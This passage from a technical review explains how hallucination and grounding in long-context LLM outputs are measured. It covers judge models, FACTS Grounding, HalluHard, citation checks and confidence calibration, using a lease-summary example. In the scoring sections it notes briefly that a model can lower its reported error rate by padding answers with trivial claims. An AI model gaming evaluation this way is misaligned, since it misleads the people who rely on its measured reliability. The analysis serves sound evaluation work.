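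Evidence on the newest models is also lacking. Roig tested only open-weight models available at the end of 2025, and Ebrahimzadeh and Salili chose smaller commercial models that companies use for high-volume work. The more recent *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. It found that several models did well until the tasks became harder, when performance dropped sharply, but its main findings concern difficulty, not abstention. A search found no long-context results on unanswerable questions for the frontier models of late 2026, though some may exist.

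## Checking free-form answers against long sources

A program can mark answers to RIKER's questions because each question has a short answer in a database. The housing company also wants longer texts, such as a two-page summary of the terms in its 300 leases, and no answer key lists every correct statement such a summary could contain. Checking the summary against the leases by hand is slow, so evaluators usually use a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether the source supports each claim. The score then depends partly on how the evaluator divides the summary into claims and on the judge's mistakes.

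### From a summary to a score

The usual method has four steps. A model splits the summary into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. A search finds the passages most likely to be relevant to each claim. The judge reads them and labels the claim supported, contradicted or not found. Claims labeled contradicted or not found count as unsupported. Finally, the evaluator combines the labels into a rate.

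Each step can go wrong. Suppose the summary gives a tenant's rent as $1,450 until March and $1,600 afterwards. If the splitting step drops the dates, it produces two contradictory claims. If the search misses the amendment that raised the rent, the judge will label a supported claim as not found. That label is especially unreliable because it applies to all 180,000 tokens, while the judge may have been given only a few hundred. Giving the judge the whole bundle removes the search step but brings back the problems of a long input.

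The choice of unit and denominator matters even when every label is right. For example, a summary might contain this sentence: "Maria Okafor pays $1,450 a month under a 24-month lease that began on 1 March 2025, allows one cat and requires 60 days' notice." Her lease confirms the rent, term and start date, but it bans pets and does not mention notice.

| What the evaluator counts | Count | Out of | Rate |
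|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Unsupported halves (rent, term and start date; cat and notice) | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Unsupported claims, one per detail | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| The same, plus "Okafor is a tenant" and "Okafor has a lease" | 2 | 7 | 29% |
| Contradicted claims, leaving out those not found | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Contradicted claims, out of all five | 1 | 5 | 20% |

All six rates correctly describe the same sentence. The fourth row shows how a model can lower its rate by adding trivial claims. If the sentence belongs to a summary with 45 other claims, all supported, 4% of the summary's claims are unsupported. A test that fails any response with an unsupported claim would score the same summary zero.

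### Scoring whole responses

FACTS Grounding pairs each request with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. A judge model passes a response only if everything in it is grounded in the prompt or needs no grounding. The second version uses two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and averages their scores.

A vague response can easily pass this check, so the judges also fail responses that don't address the request. In an example from *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response says that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this answer, but it doesn't explain why revenue fell.

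In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score (74.2%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%), Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) and Claude 4.5 Opus (62.1%). Far fewer than a quarter of the models' claims may have been unsupported. If each response makes 20 claims, and each claim has an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, about 74% of responses will contain no unsupported claim.

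The models in second and third place are also the judges. The benchmark uses judges from two companies because models tend to favour their own outputs, but averaging their scores only reduces this bias when both judges are competing. Those two models may still rank highly simply because they are good at the task. The benchmark is better protected against models that have trained on the test. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Kaggle, which runs the leaderboard, keeps some prompts private and does the testing.

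The best score was higher a year earlier, when Google DeepMind (2024) launched the test and listed an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash at 83.6%. The test has since changed its judges and their instructions but kept the same prompts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* compares the old and new judges on 320 human-rated responses, and its published precision and recall imply the following counts.

| Judge | Version of the test | Caught, of 68 ungrounded responses | Wrongly failed, of 252 grounded responses |
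|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First | 10 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First | 19 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | First | 20 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Second | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | Second | 46 | 69 |

The new judges catch far more ungrounded responses but also fail more grounded ones, and both changes lower scores. At these rates, if one in five of a model's responses were ungrounded, the old judges would score the model at about 86% and the new ones at about 71%. The drop in the top score is therefore not evidence that models got worse.

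The researchers compared these judges using a measure that gives grounded and ungrounded responses equal weight. Accuracy would be a poor way to choose between them, because GPT-5 judged 72% of the 320 responses correctly, while a program that passed every response would have judged 79% correctly.

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs another widely cited leaderboard, which ranks models by how often their summaries are inconsistent with the source document. Vectara has since replaced the original documents with a larger, harder set meant to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's rate on the old set can't be compared with its rate on the new one, although both are called "hallucination rate".

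### Asking the model for its evidence

An evaluator can avoid searching the source for evidence by asking the model to cite it. *L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divided sources of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens into numbered chunks and asked 11 models to cite a supporting chunk by number for each statement. A small model trained to recognise entailment then checked whether the cited chunks supported the statement.

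Citation recall measures whether the cited chunks fully support the statements, and citation precision falls when a model cites irrelevant chunks. For example, an answer that gives Okafor's rent and cites her lease along with two irrelevant leases has full recall but a precision of one-third. F1 combines recall and precision. The results below are for the needle-in-a-haystack task, where the answer score measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one.

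| Model | Answer score | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 82.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.6 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2-57B | 94.2 | 15.8 |

The answers were almost equally good, but the citations varied in quality. Tang and colleagues conclude that open models rely more on what they learned in training than on the context. That may be true for questions about well-known articles, but it probably doesn't explain this result, because a model is unlikely to have learned an arbitrary hidden sentence in training. Qwen2-57B probably found the sentence but gave the wrong chunk number. A bad citation therefore doesn't prove that the source doesn't support the claim, but it does prevent the reader from checking quickly.

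These models date from 2024. To lengthen the sources, the researchers added text from other test items and filtered out passages that shared more than a few names with the original. This made the test easier in one respect than a lease bundle, where the same landlords and agents appear throughout.

A citation can also fail because the source doesn't exist. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checks for this separately. The test has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and coding, and a second model generates two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. For each claim, the judge decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim, and the claim counts as a hallucination if either answer is no. In one example, a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA for the claim that SimpleQA's questions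 cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper says that the answers should not change over time.

The difference between the two failures is clearest in the results for research questions.

| Model | Source failures | Support failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

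Web search removed most failures to cite a real source, but it was much less effective at making claims match their sources, especially for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues point out that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. They also report that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers. Claude's lower rate of mismatches may therefore reflect its choice of easier-to-read sources.

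These rates are not directly comparable with rates for the lease bundle. Without web search, the models cited from memory, so the input contained no source. Even with search, the test measures whether the cited source supports a claim, and another page in the input might support the claim when the cited source does not.

The headline result, a 30.2% hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, also averages three claim-level rates with one response-level rate. In law, research and medicine, the researchers sampled up to five claims from each response and calculated the share that failed. In coding, they counted a whole response as a failure if it contained any invented package, import or function call. Capping the number of claims stops long responses from dominating the result, but a model can still lower its rate by adding trivial claims.

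### What judges miss

People who know a source well can catch errors that automatic judges miss. In *FABLES* (2024), by Kim, Chang and colleagues, annotators checked 3,158 claims from model-written summaries of 26 recent books, with each annotator working on books they had already read. Most of the unfaithful claims concerned events or the states of characters, and disproving one usually took indirect reasoning about the story, often because no single sentence contradicted it. None of the automatic judges agreed closely with the readers, and they were especially poor at detecting unfaithful claims. Those judges are now old, but the same difficulty would arise in checking a claim about a landlord's usual practice across 300 leases.

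Newer judges agree with people more often, at least when the evidence is short. Fan and colleagues compared three judges with two postgraduate students on more than 120 claims from ten responses about research.

| Comparison | Agreement on whether the source exists | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students' consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
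| OpenAI model with web search, with the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

SAFE is an older method that reads only the snippets in a list of search results. A snippet rarely includes a table or a footnote, so SAFE can label a true claim unsupported when the evidence is further down the page. HalluHard's judge fetches the full text of pages and PDFs, then selects up to about 1,500 words for the decision. That should help, but its lead of six percentage points over SAFE is only suggestive because so few claims were tested. Students took about ten hours to label them, which is why such samples tend to be small.

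Agreement rates also don't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested seven models as judges on 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court. They used a language model to write 849 supported claims from 85 decisions, then had it alter them. Some altered claims contradicted the decision, for example by reversing the outcome or attributing the majority's holding to a dissent. Others added something the decision doesn't mention, such as a precedent or the length of a defendant's sentence. Each model received the full decision with one claim at a time. The table gives the combined results for all seven models.

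| Correct label | Judged supported | Judged contradicted | Judged not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 97.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Contradicted | 4.3% | 94.3% | 1.4% |
| Not found | 15.4% | 5.4% | 79.2% |

The judges accepted claims not found in the source more than three times as often as claims the source contradicted. This fits the AbsenceBench results on missing lines. A judge can point to the sentence that contradicts a claim, but no such sentence exists for an invented detail. Invented precedents were the hardest to catch. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 3.7% of the not-found claims, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted 48.8%.

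Some of the apparent mistakes are arguable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The court never uses those words in its decision, but it says that the defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers that offence. Demir and Canbaz count the claim as not found, while most of the model judges labelled it supported, and a lawyer might agree with them. As with the running times of the three films, the label depends on how much background knowledge a reader may use. The researchers based the labels on how they constructed each claim, so human readers might have disagreed with others too. They had also used Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest accuracy at 97%, to help prepare their examples, and that may have given it an advantage.

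Demir and Canbaz suggest combining judges, because all seven were wrong together on only eight claims. However, weak judges can outvote a strong one. At least four of the seven were wrong on 158 claims, so a majority vote could fail on up to 4.7% of the set, compared with about 3% for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) shows that judges with the same overall score can make opposite mistakes. Decision models choose from a fixed set of verdicts and return a probability for each, which makes them much cheaper than judges that write text. The study compared five of them with gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose language model, on several kinds of error. To test whether judges detect claims that conflict with a supplied source or lack support in it, the study used 2,675 human-annotated responses. The balanced accuracy in the table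 is the average of two percentages, the share of bad responses and the share of good responses that the judge labelled correctly.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Bad responses missed | Good responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% |
| jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| gpt-6-sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% |

A company that wants a person to review every doubtful lease summary might prefer gpt-6-sol, while one that deletes flagged summaries automatically would do better with pplx. Some of gpt-6-sol's false alarms could be real errors that the annotators missed, but someone would have to reread those responses to find out.

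The judges' confidence is a limited guide to their mistakes. Across all the kinds of error in the study, gpt-6-sol gave 88% of its verdicts a probability of at least 0.9, and these included 69% of its mistakes. A person who reviewed only the other 12% would see fewer than a third of the mistakes. The decision models were mostly less overconfident. Sending the best decision model's least confident verdicts to another model raised balanced accuracy on source-based errors by two percentage points, while a simple majority vote lowered it.

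### Correcting for the judge's errors

If an evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, a little algebra can correct the reported rate. Let p be the true share of unsupported claims, s the share of unsupported claims that the judge catches, and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is

r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If 5% of claims are unsupported, a judge that catches 70% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones will flag 0.70 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 3.5% + 4.75% = 8.25% of all claims. More than half of its flags are false alarms, because supported claims are much more common. The next table applies the formula to this judge and to the three from the study of decision models. That study judged whole responses, but the formula works for any unit.

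| Judge | Reported if the true rate is 1% | Reported if it is 5% | Reported if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 5% | 5.65% | 8.25% | 18.0% |
| pplx | 3.9% | 6.5% | 16.3% |
| jev | 15.1% | 17.7% | 27.4% |
| gpt-6-sol | 29.5% | 32.1% | 41.9% |

The first judge overestimates the error rate when the true rate is below about 14% and underestimates it when the true rate is higher. It also shrinks differences between models. If two models have true error rates of 1% and 5%, their true rates differ by a factor of 5, but their reported rates differ by less than a factor of 1.5.

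Solving the formula for p gives

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

With the numbers above, (8.25% − 5%) / (70% − 5%) recovers the true rate of 5%. The correction requires good estimates of s and especially f. If the judge flags 3% of supported claims instead of 5%, the same reported rate implies a true rate of 7.8%, and if it flags 7%, the true rate is 2.0%. A ten-point error in s changes the estimate much less, to 5.9% if s is 60% or 4.3% if s is 80%.

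A human-labelled sample can provide these estimates or give the true rate directly. Suppose the company's summaries contain 10,000 claims. The judge from the first row of the table would sort them as follows, although the company sees only the bottom row.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Supported | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| All claims | 825 | 9,175 | 10,000 |

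The company asks people to check 200 flagged claims and 400 passed ones, both chosen at random. On average, they will find about 85 unsupported claims among the flagged ones, or 42.4%, and six or seven among the passed ones, or about 1.6%. Weighting each share by the size of its group gives

8.25% × 42.4% + 91.75% × 1.6% ≈ 5%

Checking only the flagged claims, where most errors seem to be, would miss the 150 errors that the judge passed and give an estimate of 3.5%.

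With 600 labels, the standard error of the combined estimate is about 0.65 percentage points. Without the judge, 600 randomly chosen claims labelled by people would give a standard error of about 0.9 points, and matching the combined estimate would take roughly 1,130 labels. An imperfect judge can therefore nearly halve the number of claims people need to label, but it can't replace human labelling. The sample should include claims from many summaries, because claims from the same text often share an error. In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation.

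Error rates measured on one set of outputs may not apply to another. On the 320 human-rated responses, the current FACTS judges passed an average of 78% of the grounded responses and 42% of the ungrounded ones. If those rates held for every model, scores would range from 42% for a model whose responses were all ungrounded to 78% for a perfect model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% would mean that about 90% of its responses were grounded. However, OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and its o4-mini 29.3%, both below that range. Either many of their responses failed the separate check for relevance, or the judges' error rates differ from model to model.

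The value of s also depends on the kind of error. In Demir and Canbaz's test, the average detection rate was about 96% for contradictions but only 85% for invented additions. If the housing company switched to a model that made fewer contradictions and more additions, s would fall even with the same judge. The labelled claims should therefore come from the same model and the same kind of documents as the claims the company wants to measure.

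People make mistakes as well. The two students in the HalluHard study disagreed about support for 7.5% of the claims, which is more than the 5% error rate in the example. Having two people label each claim and settle their disagreements reduces mistakes but takes at least twice the work.

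## Whether a model's confidence identifies its unsupported answers

Checking answers against 300 leases takes a lot of work, even with a judge. If the model were less confident when it had no support, the housing company could check or withhold only the least confident answers. For this to work, some form of confidence must separate unsupported answers from the rest, whether it is a token probability, a stated percentage, agreement between samples or cautious wording.

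Most studies test whether a model's confidence predicts correct answers, but a correct answer can be unsupported by the source text. For example, a model could be highly confident in the true date of Okafor's building, and that confidence would not show that the leases don't mention the date.

### Measuring how useful confidence is

Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions about the leases and gives a confidence percentage with each answer. Suppose also that 100 of the answers are unsupported and the 900 supported answers are all correct.

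| Stated confidence | Answers | Unsupported | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 30 | 94% |
| 90% | 300 | 30 | 90% |
| 70% | 200 | 40 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

If the company withholds every answer with confidence below 90%, it keeps 800 answers, 60 of them unsupported. The share of unsupported answers falls only from 10% to 7.5%. The 200 withheld answers include 160 supported ones, four for each unsupported answer caught. Withholding these 200 is worthwhile only if an unsupported answer does more than four times as much harm as a supported one does good.

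A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the kept answers (the risk) against the share of answers kept (the coverage) as the threshold changes. Here the risk is 10% at full coverage, 7.5% at 80% coverage and 6% at 50%. If confidence separated errors from correct answers perfectly, the risk would reach zero at 90% coverage. The curve shows what share of answers must be withheld to reach a given error rate, but only for one mix of questions. A company whose tenants ask harder questions would get a different curve from the same model.

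Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether the percentages are accurate. The evaluator sorts N answers into M bins by confidence, with n_m answers in bin m, and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

In the example, ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.045. The average confidence of 90.5% is half a point above the accuracy of 90%, because overconfidence in the highest-confidence answers nearly cancels underconfidence in the lowest. ECE can't be smaller than that overall gap, but it can be much larger. A model that stated 90% for all 1,000 answers would have an ECE of zero, but the company couldn't use those percentages to choose which answers to check.

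The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence separates supported answers from unsupported ones. The curve plots the share of supported answers kept against the share of unsupported answers kept at each confidence threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random supported answer has higher confidence than a random unsupported one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example's AUROC is 0.64.

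AUROC depends only on how the model's percentages rank its answers. If the model halved every percentage, the AUROC would still be 0.64, while the ECE would rise to about 0.45. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of long-running agents, points out that recalibration cannot change the AUROC if it preserves the order of the percentages. Such recalibration can make the percentages more accurate, but it won't help the company catch more unsupported answers without withholding more answers overall.

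*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) measures the high-confidence error rate, which is the percentage of cases in which a system gives a wrong verdict with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10. Readers are least likely to question these errors. On 60 questions about Indian contract law, the rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT (4 cases), 15.0% for Perplexity (9 cases) and 31.7% for Meta AI (19 cases). The prompt told the systems to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised their stated confidence.

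The rate of high-confidence errors also depends on the denominator. With a cut-off of 90%, the lease example has 60 such errors, which are 6% of all answers, 7.5% of high-confidence answers and 60% of all errors. A model can also get a rate of zero by never stating high confidence.

### Stated percentages

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, compared stated confidence with accuracy in 11 models of the 2024–25 generation. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%.

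The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on the easiest ones, a pattern that psychologists also find in people. For one set of questions, the models had to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and state the chance that the prediction was within a given number of years. The true chance can be calculated from life tables. When the prediction had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%.

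Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that difficulty lowers accuracy directly, while confidence follows accuracy only loosely and so doesn't fall far enough. Long inputs would then be risky if they make a question harder without a matching drop in the model's confidence. Short passages gave a more encouraging result, with nearly all the models underconfident on reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance test. Those questions are the study's nearest equivalent to asking about a single lease.

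A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models the same question and answer twice, once with the answer in the model's turn of the conversation and once in the user's. Their confidence, given as a percentage, was 18.1 points higher on average when the answer was in the model's turn. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 for Qwen3-30B. When the models instead chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high", the average difference was 26.8 points.

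The researchers suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence as a percentage. This improved calibration in their tests, but the design favoured any method that lowers confidence. They asked about all four options of each multiple-choice question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong. If a model answers 90% of lease questions correctly, presenting its answers this way might lower its confidence too far. If the method lowers confidence equally for good and bad answers, it also won't make them easier to tell apart.

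Some models' stated confidence contains almost no information about whether their answers are right. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the 3-billion-parameter on-device model that Apple offers to app developers. The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, with an AUROC of 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. When asked 110 questions with false premises, similar to the one about Daniel Reyes's rent, it gave a confident invented answer to 69.1% of them, compared with 7.3% to 26.4% for three other small models.

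The wording of the answers was no more helpful. Pandey and colleagues compared 858 correct and 2,161 wrong answers, all with high stated confidence, on 15 features that a user could see, including length, hedging and specific detail. A classifier using all 15 had an AUROC of only 0.55. A larger model might hedge more informatively, but a plain, specific answer may still be unsupported.

### Agreement between samples

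Repeated sampling measures how consistently a model answers, instead of relying on the model's description of its confidence. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, used it with 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Their measure is 100% when every sample selects the same option, and it falls as the samples spread over more options. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm.

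| What the models received | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when harmfully wrong | Harmful errors | Harmful errors with confidence of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 94.9% | 87.8% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Evidence written by a clinician | 94.1% | 98.5% | 85.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 96.8% | 93.0% | 10.3% | 8.0% |

About two-thirds of the harmful errors in the first row would pass an 80% threshold. The multi-step search raised accuracy by 4.6 points but left the rate of confident harmful errors unchanged. Clinician-written evidence reduced those errors substantially, but the clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote it, so no real system could match it. Filling the context window with retrieved passages raised accuracy by only half a point and took 50% longer.

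Checking agreement between samples looked much better in Pandey and colleagues' study. Agreement between five samples gave an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics, although the model's stated confidence percentages were near chance on both. Abstaining when the samples disagreed raised accuracy among the remaining answers from 43% to 83%. The question format may explain some of the difference between the studies, because a model with four or five options will often repeat a guess by chance, while a model that guesses freely can produce a different name each time. The Apple model also made many more errors to begin with.

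Repeated sampling detects guesses that vary. If the model is equally likely to give any of 20 plausible rents for Reyes, the chance that five samples agree is 1 in 160,000. But suppose, as before, that Reyna's lease leads the model to answer $1,450 in 90% of samples. Five samples then agree about 59% of the time, as often as they would for a correct answer about Okafor that also appears in 90% of samples. Drawing 500 samples would estimate both 90% figures more precisely but would not distinguish the wrong answer from the correct one. Asking again without Reyna's lease in the bundle might expose the error, but only someone who already suspected that lease would think to remove it.

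Semantic entropy, a refinement of the method, groups samples by meaning before measuring how much they vary. This prevents false alarms caused by differences in wording, but it can't detect an error that the model repeats across samples. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) note in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* that semantic entropy's developers treated confidently wrong answers as a separate problem.

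Asking several models only partly solves the problem, because they can share an error. In the radiology study, all three members of an ensemble chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions when they had no evidence, and on 6.5% with ordinary retrieval. Errors also clustered on particular questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, more than half of the 34 models made a harmful error.

### Token probabilities and internal states

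Token probabilities take little compute because they need only one answer, but they mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. In one of Yeom and colleagues' examples, the right answer was St Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a total probability of 0.50 to first tokens that fitted this answer, mainly "Saint" (0.24), "C" (0.13) and "St" (0.12). It gave 0.31 to "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, so greedy decoding produced the wrong answer even though the right one had a higher total probability.

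They found that the models put at least 0.2 of the probability on the right answer's first token in 16% to 47% of wrong answers, depending on the model, and argue that larger models often fail despite knowing the answer. The evidence for that is weaker than it seems, because in about four-fifths of these cases the model chose a fitting first token and then went wrong, as when the answer was Adam Smith and it wrote "Adam Levine". A high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that the model knew the answer was Adam Smith.

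Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, tested how the supplied text affects token-level confidence. They sampled 15 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models received no passage, a correct passage, or a version that another model had rewritten to include a plausible falsehood. One of their uncertainty measures uses the K highest scores, a₁ to a_K, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

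uncertainty = K / [(a₁ + 1) + (a₂ + 1) + … + (a_K + 1)]

This measure treats high scores as strong evidence and assigns them low uncertainty. Adding the same positive number to every score lowers the measured uncertainty but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the measure uses information that the probabilities don't contain.

Uncertainty fell when a correct passage turned wrong answers into right ones, but it stayed low when a misleading passage turned right answers into wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues correctly describe the second result as a mismatch between confidence and correctness. But the misleading passage supports the wrong answer, as Lindqvist's lease supports his mistyped rent, so a model that repeats it has not made an unsupported claim. The result is still worrying for the leases, because if a relevant-looking passage is enough to keep uncertainty low, Reyna's lease could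 have the same effect on a question about Reyes. The study didn't test passages about the wrong person.

The researchers also trained classifiers on the models' internal states at the most uncertain tokens. The classifiers detected unreliable answers better than the uncertainty scores alone.

The pattern of token probabilities across an answer is more informative than their average. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) trained a small network on the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The network detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.56 for answer length. Its F1 score was 0.67, compared with 0.43 for the best method using averages. A separate network must be trained for each language model. On RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied sources, a detector that reads the text did better, although it had been trained on that dataset.

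Average token probability may be especially unreliable for long answers. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that its expected calibration error rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to above 0.5 near the end. A two-page summary of the leases would therefore need another measure, or at least a correction for each claim's position.

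### What post-training does to calibration

Pretraining encourages calibrated token probabilities, but post-training has other goals. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how post-training affects calibration on MMLU, using the probabilities of the four answer letters. They also tested the post-trained models without the chat format, which marks the user's and the model's turns.

| Model | ECE after pretraining | After post-training, no chat format | After post-training, with chat format |
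|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Across all six models, post-training raised expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.13, and the chat format added 0.03. Accuracy rose by about 5 points in total. Most of the increase in calibration error therefore comes from the change in the weights, and the increase varies greatly between developers and model sizes.

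Yeom and colleagues found a similar effect in individual errors. They looked at cases where a model began a wrong answer despite giving the right one substantial probability. In post-trained Llama models, the probability of the wrong first token rose from 0.33 with 1 billion parameters to 0.49 with 70 billion. In the pretrained versions, it stayed at about 0.30 regardless of size. They conclude that post-training makes models commit more strongly to both right and wrong answers.

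It isn't clear whether asking a post-trained model for a percentage avoids the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which stated percentages were better calibrated than token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found the opposite on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. Stated percentages had a higher ECE than token probabilities for every post-trained model in the main comparison. They exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 points, probably in part because the test was hard for these models, which answered only 16% to 29% of the questions correctly.

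Post-training can also improve calibration if developers reward it. *CALIBER* (2026) describes training a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning about mathematics problems. ECE fell on those problems and on two other datasets, one of science questions and one of trivia, though some miscalibration remained on both.

### Longer reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, and studies disagree about whether this helps calibration. On Michael and colleagues' questions about age at death, reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. However, the two groups differed in many ways besides reasoning. A reasoning model can also work out the probability in these questions from general facts about mortality, whereas a question about the contents of a lease doesn't allow a similar calculation.

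*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. With a larger reasoning budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident about statements from climate reports. But the model's task was to predict how confident the reports' expert authors were, not to assess its own answers.

In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), stated confidence fell along with accuracy as reasoning grew longer, as it should in a calibrated model. Expected calibration error rose modestly in small models beyond 10,000 tokens of reasoning, but not in DeepSeek-R1. The study did not control the length of reasoning, so harder questions may explain both the longer reasoning and the errors.

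*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) varies the budget, but its figures are inconsistent. It reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.015 for an 8-billion-parameter model at the largest budget, and an average overconfidence above 0.25 at every budget. On the same answers, ECE can't be smaller than average overconfidence.

These studies don't justify a general rule that reasoning makes confidence more or less reliable. A more accurate model also isn't necessarily better calibrated. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which included Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.1, found that accuracy and calibration tended to improve together on missing steps in proofs, but the correlation was far from perfect.

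### Whether calibration survives a long input

A company might test confidence on single leases, find that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and apply the same threshold to a whole bundle of leases. A search found few studies that measure calibration at different input lengths. None varied the size of a document collection up to 100,000 tokens or more and reported calibration at each length, though such a study may exist.

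*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) comes closest to addressing this question. The study put irrelevant text from Shakespeare's plays before mathematics and science problems. With this text added, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on olympiad mathematics shrank from an average of 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. The effect on accuracy varied widely between models. On a set of difficult science questions, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at 89.6%.

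To separate the effect of the extra text from that of the reasoning, the researchers took nearly complete reasoning from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. It ended its reasoning within 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text, and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text before the problem. The irrelevant text also made words that often introduce a second check, such as "wait" and "alternatively", less common. When the researchers asked the model at the same point for its confidence as a percentage, it gave higher figures with the irrelevant text present. The problem and the reasoning so far were identical, so the irrelevant text must have raised the model's confidence without giving it any reason for the increase.

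Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, found a similar effect with much shorter inputs. Adding two irrelevant passages to one that contained the answer raised the average stated confidence of two 8-billion-parameter models and lowered their AUROC by 8.6% and 15.7%. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples improved calibration, but it followed the rule that a model should rely on what it learned in training when retrieved passages conflict. That rule may make general-knowledge answers more accurate, but it would be wrong for the leases and could also produce confident claims that the input doesn't support.

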